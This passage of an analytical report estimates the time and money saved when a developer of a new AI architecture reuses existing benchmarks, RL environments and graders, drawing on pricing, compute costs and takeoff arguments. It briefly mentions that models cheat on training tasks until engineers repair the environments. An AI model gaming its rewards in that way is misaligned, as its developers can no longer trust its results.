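These biases did not stop neural networks in speech, vision or translation, where the eventual gains were large. The same biases would be a greater obstacle to a new architecture that started slightly behind transformers and needed years of tuning to overtake them.

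### How much did the tests contribute?

| Change | Inherited test | First clear success | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | TIMIT, then Switchboard | 2009 | Four major research groups by 2012 |
| Image recognition | ImageNet contest, begun in 2010 | 2012 | Nearly all entries by 2014 |
| Machine translation | WMT test sets and BLEU | 2014 | Google's service from late 2016 |
| Small recurrent models | ARC-AGI-1, from 2019 | June 2025 | Many follow-up models by 2026, but only for puzzles |

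In the first three cases, the new method spread within two or three years of its first clear success. This doesn't include the time researchers needed to find a version that worked, which was about two decades in speech. An inherited test can shorten the time between a good result and its acceptance, but it may do little to help researchers get that result sooner.

Computing power also grew during this period. Graphics processors made training speech networks 10 to 100 times faster, and AlexNet, with its 60 million parameters, depended on them too. Dotan and Milli cite an estimate that the computing power behind leading AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every three and a half months afterwards, so annual growth rose from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of about 11. The Switchboard comparison rules out extra data as the cause of the network's lead, because both systems trained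 on the same 309 hours. It can't show how long other laboratories would have taken to believe the result without a familiar test.

To tell whether inherited tests sped up these changes, we would need a similar field that made the same change without shared tests. Fields without shared tests, such as much of clinical research, differ too much from speech and vision in other ways to serve as a comparison. People also remember the speech and vision cases because the new method won. Methods that did badly on inherited tests and disappeared are harder to find, and some of them might have deserved a longer trial.

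## How much time and money would reuse save?

Replacing a leading laboratory's tools would cost from tens of millions of dollars to a few billion, depending on how many of them a developer needed. Reuse would probably save less calendar time than one would expect from those costs. Hundreds of people can build environments while a separate team designs the model, so a rich laboratory might have the tools ready before the model.

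### What would the tools cost to replace?

Most of the dollar prices below come from a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use environments. The price of a website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), and the prices in yuan come from *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

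| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One training task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website for an agent to practise on | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Record of one user's actions (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $140 to $430 |
| Record of a complete piece of work (China) | About 10,000 yuan, or $1,400 |

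At these prices, 20,000 tasks, 200 website copies and ten elaborate workplace simulations would cost $11 million to $47 million. Exclusive rights could raise the total to between $44 million and $235 million. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for its ChatGPT Agent. They add that labs already routinely buy each copy once and reuse it for their own later models.

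The largest developers spend far more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Mercor, which hires experts to write tasks and grading criteria, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 (周, 2026, *揭秘Mercor*). About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from model developers.

Barnett and colleagues proposed a scale of about 10,000 years of continuous human work, which would require a still larger collection. If each task takes a person 40 hours, that is about 2.2 million tasks. At $2,000 each, they would cost $4.4 billion, though tasks that long would probably cost more than $2,000 each.

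The price a laboratory paid for its tools can be a poor guide to their value. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors, until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Chinese laboratories now test each supplier's data by training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. A newcomer that inherited only the data that passed these tests would also avoid paying for the rejected data.

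### Most of the bill is for computing

Even free tasks have to be run. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost of one task by assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five training runs brings the total computing cost to $2,400, which a developer with a new architecture would still have to pay. Reusing the task would therefore save about 8% of the combined cost of the task and computing for a $200 task, and about 45% for a $2,000 task.

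The share is probably smaller still across a whole company. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The $1 billion a year it had discussed spending on environments would be about 2.5% of that figure annualized, although its environment spending may have grown since.

One advantage of inherited tasks is that a new system hasn't practised on them yet. In a recorded discussion from his employer, Mechanize, Erdil says that a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, because too much repetition is undesirable. A task that an established model can no longer learn much from could still teach a new system, unless the new system's pretraining text included older models' attempts at it.

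### What could a small team get?

A small team can download many existing environments and tasks. NVIDIA offers NeMo Gym, and the company Prime Intellect runs an open hub where developers share environments. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes an environment as a package of the task, the harness and the grading criteria, so a team that downloads one gets working software as well as a list of problems. Open collections of coding tasks are also large; SWE-rebench, for example, contains 21,336 tasks.

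The best tools for other kinds of work are mostly private. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and found that most keep them closed and supply them to laboratories under exclusive contracts. Google already owns Sheets, Docs and other widely used products, so it doesn't need to build copies of them. Open collections are strongest in coding and mathematics, the fields where environments first became common. A small team would therefore have much less to reuse for office work, where Barber and Denain found demand growing quickly.

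The team could buy some of what it lacked. One researcher told Barber and Denain about contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, which a well-funded start-up could afford. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes report that some sellers offer standard datasets to several buyers. The article also says that training a large Qwen model on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists raised its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. At $200 to $2,000 each, 1,928 tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million.

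Money can't replace all of the experience behind a private collection. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how laboratories find a weakness in a model, order new environments to correct it, and repeat the process. By one count that Dagher cites, four US companies have over 75% of the market. These companies have learned from years of such orders. Dagher wants the US government to stop them from selling to Chinese AI developers, but would exempt environments open to everyone. If the proposal became law, a Chinese laboratory with a new architecture would depend more on public tools and domestic suppliers.

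### Why a year of work may save no time

Reuse can save a lot of work without saving any time. Suppose a laboratory needs nine months to design and scale up a new architecture and four months to pretrain it. It also needs 12 months to build environments and graders. The final stage, reinforcement learning, can start once both the model and the tools are ready.

If a second team builds the tools alongside the model, it finishes in month 12 and the model is ready in month 13, so reusing existing tools would save the second team's wages but no calendar time. If the second team needs the finished model's answers before it can start, it works from month 13 to month 25, and reuse could save 12 months.

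Real projects probably fall between these extremes. Suppose nine months of the tool-building can happen in advance and three must wait. The tools are then ready in month 16. If inherited tools would need one month of adjustment to the new model, reuse saves two months. As long as the advance work fits into the first 13 months, the saving is:

time saved = tool-building that must wait for the model − adjustment of the inherited tools

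Most tool-building can be done before the new model exists. Programmers can copy a website, for example, and lawyers can write grading criteria. Dagher gives the example of Mercor, which had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building simulated firms, with internal files and working software, for one recent set of tests. If each worked that long, the total was 1,280 to 2,560 working days, or roughly five to ten person-years. Working at the same time, they could have finished in two weeks.

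Finding flaws takes longer, because a model has to attempt the tasks before engineers can see how it cheats. Barber and Denain's interviewees described many rounds of repairs. They also wanted tasks that the model being trained could solve at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers can measure this only by running that model. They also need the new system's answers before they can refit reward models to them.

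Existing models can shorten even this part, because engineers can use a transformer to find many of the flaws before they run a new architecture in the environment. Small early versions of the new architecture can help measure how difficult the tasks are, although the final version may solve different ones. The first developers to build such tools had no equally capable models to test them with, so they probably took longer than a newcomer would.

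A small team might still save many months. If the same ten engineers must build both the model and the tools, they can't do all the work at once. In the invented example, they would need up to 25 months even if none of the tool-building had to wait for the model. They could hire a contractor, but one founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them.

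### Abandoning bad designs sooner

Existing tests could save more time before the final model exists, by showing which designs are not worth scaling up. Suppose a laboratory has six possible designs, five of which will fail, and recognising each failure takes three months without existing tests but one month with them. If the laboratory tries the designs one after another and reaches the good one last, the tests save ten months, compared with only two if six teams work at once.

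This saving depends on the tests rarely rejecting the good design by mistake. If such a mistake would cause a two-year delay, the ten-month saving is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below about 42%. For the two-month saving, the limit is about 8%. A laboratory can reduce the risk by running several kinds of test and abandoning a design only if it fails all of them.

Public benchmarks are enough for much of this work, so a small team could benefit nearly as much as a large one. It might even benefit more, because it is less able to try every design at once. There is little evidence from practice. The closest is a statement in the Forbes report, relayed by EconoTimes, that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese laboratories spend testing approaches to training. That statement concerns training methods for familiar models, but the same reasoning applies to a new architecture.

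Existing tests are least suited to the designs that most need a fair trial. A hybrid that predicts tokens will get a useful score on a cheap multiple-choice test early on. A system that learns from its own experience may score zero for months whether or not it has promise, so its developers would have to write simpler tests to find out.

### Can AI rebuild the tools cheaply?

Inheritance would be worth less if AI could build equally good tools for almost nothing. In coding, automation has already come a long way. Kourabi and Patel explain how SWE-rebench turns the public history of software projects into tasks:

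1. The software collects about 450,000 proposed changes from 30,000 projects.
2. It keeps changes that solved a described problem, entered the main version of the project and added or altered tests.
3. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it and running its tests.
4. The software runs the tests before and after the change, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before it and all of them pass after it.

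Only 21,336 tasks survived, or 4.7% of the changes. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would cost a laboratory $4.3 million to $43 million, although tasks made to order would usually be better. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, so collections of this size are large enough for serious use.

Another project, SWE-smith, installs the current version of a codebase and creates new faults in it, so it doesn't depend on finding suitable changes. It does this by methods such as deleting a loop or asking a model to introduce a subtle error. It keeps a fault only if at least one existing test then fails. For example, it might remove the leap-year rule from a working date function and keep that fault because a test for 29 February now fails.

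Barnett and colleagues propose replication training for much larger tasks. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to solve the task first. They suggest starting with small command-line tools and moving on to websites and professional software. They acknowledge that exact copying is an unusual job for a programmer.

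Companies that sell expert work are also automating. Dagher notes that Mercor's chief executive has confirmed the company spends more on AI tokens than on employees. That comparison probably excludes its contractors, who received about two thirds of its revenue according to 周, so people still do much of the work.

Erdil and colleagues doubt that cheap tasks can replace careful ones, because they think tasks produced by software in bulk are less varied and have less informative rewards. They also argue that buying a poor task for $100 is a false economy if a laboratory spends $2,400 on computing for each task. In August 2025 they predicted that leading laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their employer sells expensive environments and so gains if customers agree, but some buyers have also had trouble with tasks made by software. A researcher told Barber and Denain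 that AI-written copies of websites are often too buggy to be useful.

Benchmarks can have faults even after people have screened them. People had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but a check of 138 of them found substantial problems in 59.4%, Huxiu reports, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. A record of known faults is therefore useful to a laboratory that reuses a collection, and a newly generated collection doesn't have one.

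Automation seems likely to reduce the value of existing ordinary coding tasks first, because an AI system can make thousands of new ones and a program can check the results. Tasks that depend on professional judgement, such as deciding whether a legal memo would satisfy a client, will keep their value longer. As models improve, they will probably take over more of that work too, and inheriting finished tools will save fewer months. But a new architecture would still rely on older ones, because transformers and hybrids would be building its tools.

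### If a new architecture improves suddenly

Estimates of what these tools are worth depend heavily on how quickly a new kind of AI is expected to improve. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that large language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has. Once developers find it and the new systems start to look relevant to general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and development, and zero to two calendar years.

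Byrnes's main evidence is that one basic brain design lets people farm, do science and build rockets. He expects a brain-like AI to learn new work in the same way, without engineers or other AI systems adapting it to each field. If he is right, an environment for practising spreadsheets would be nearly irrelevant, because the system could open a spreadsheet program and work out how to use it.

Existing tests would help little with measurement either. Byrnes expects the new systems to be unimpressive until shortly before they become extremely capable, so scores might stay near zero and then quickly reach the maximum. He also warns that a system that keeps learning may fail a test and later work out how to do the task. A low score would therefore be weak evidence of what the system could do a month later.

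His estimate of 30 person-years leaves very little time for building tools. Building Mercor's set of simulated firms alone would take a sixth to a third of those person-years. If a brain-like system needed practice in hundreds of such settings, the estimate would hold only if someone had already built them. Existing tools would then be decisive, because they could let a small group match the best models within months.

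A new AI would probably need some practice, as people do. Doctors and lawyers share a brain design but still spend years on exercises, exams and supervised work. Byrnes would reply that a machine could learn the same things far faster. He imagines a system spending a day on an unfamiliar subject and learning what would take a person months or years. No existing system can show whether it could do so without anyone correcting its work, which is the part of his argument that matters most here.

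Critics of this view expect a slower transition, perhaps six months to a few years. They point out that new technologies usually work badly at first and that developers often need a lot of computing power to get early versions working. Byrnes replies that the transition would be slow only if something specific held the new systems back between their first impressive results and superintelligence, and he can't see what that would be. Graders that stop giving useful scores could hold them back, at least for systems that learn from graded tasks. Saving three months would cut a six-month transition in half but shorten a three-year one by only 8%.

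In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, which AI companies have already done. A laboratory that adopted a new design could give it a large amount of computing power almost immediately.

The essay doesn't discuss tests and graders, but the same reasoning applies to them. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022), which depends on graders. Part of the five-year delay may therefore have come from learning how to score answers, and developers could skip that part too with a later architecture.

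Alexander also thinks large laboratories won't risk a new design while they can still improve language models by scaling them up. If progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying the ideas already available. Existing tests would be very helpful then, because the laboratories would need to compare many designs quickly. Today's leading companies would benefit most because they own the best private tools.

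Both writers expect established models to hold newcomers back at first. Byrnes says a new approach will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do something language models can't. Good public tests could reveal such an ability sooner, but they could also make a promising system look hopeless beside a mature one.

| Expected course | Importance of existing tools |
|---|---|
| A powerful new design appears suddenly but still needs practice in many fields | Decisive, because building the tools would take longer than the rest of the work |
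| A new design improves over six months to a few years | Helpful, with a saving of a few months |
| Large laboratories switch designs when language models stop improving | Helpful, mainly to the companies that own private tools |
| A brain-like system learns new work without prepared tasks | Nearly irrelevant |

The middle two rows seem most likely for systems that resemble today's models. NVIDIA's hybrids improved over several releases and needed environments throughout. For systems that learn very differently, there is too little evidence to rule out either extreme.

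### Estimated savings

Nobody has measured these savings, so the ranges below are judgments based on the prices and reasoning in this section. They compare a laboratory that can reuse existing tools with one that has the same model, money and AI assistants but must build its own tools. Each range covers the time until the system does practical work about as well as the best models then available.

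| Kind of system | Time saved with a large laboratory's private tools | Time saved with public tools only | Share of tool-building cost saved with private tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid that predicts tokens | 2 to 6 months | 1 to 4 months | 80% to 95% |
| Diffusion language model | 1 to 5 months | 1 to 3 months | 65% to 90% |
| Continual learner built on a language model | 1 to 4 months | 0 to 2 months | 40% to 70% |
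| System that learns mainly from its own experience | 0 to 2 months | 0 to 1 month | 5% to 30% |

The hybrid's range is based on the assumption that reuse would save one to three months of tool-building that would otherwise have to wait for the model, and another one to three months by eliminating bad designs. With only public tools, the team would still have to build or buy many office environments. A team too small to build the model and the tools at the same time could save more than the table shows, perhaps up to a year.

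A diffusion language model can use nearly all the same tasks and graders. Its range of savings is lower because its developers lose some cheap early tests and need more time to adapt the reward calculations to estimated probabilities. For a continual learner, a large part of the cost would go into testing what it learns and forgets over long periods, and few such tests exist yet. Its developers would also have to adapt many environments so that one task didn't affect the next.

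A system that learns mainly from its own experience can't use most of these tools until it is past its early stages. By then, it might learn so quickly that it no longer needs them, as Byrnes expects. But if it learned quickly and still needed graded practice in every profession, reuse could save well over a year, far above the range in the table. That outcome seems unlikely, perhaps a one-in-ten chance, because developers could use existing AI models to build new environments as the system progressed.
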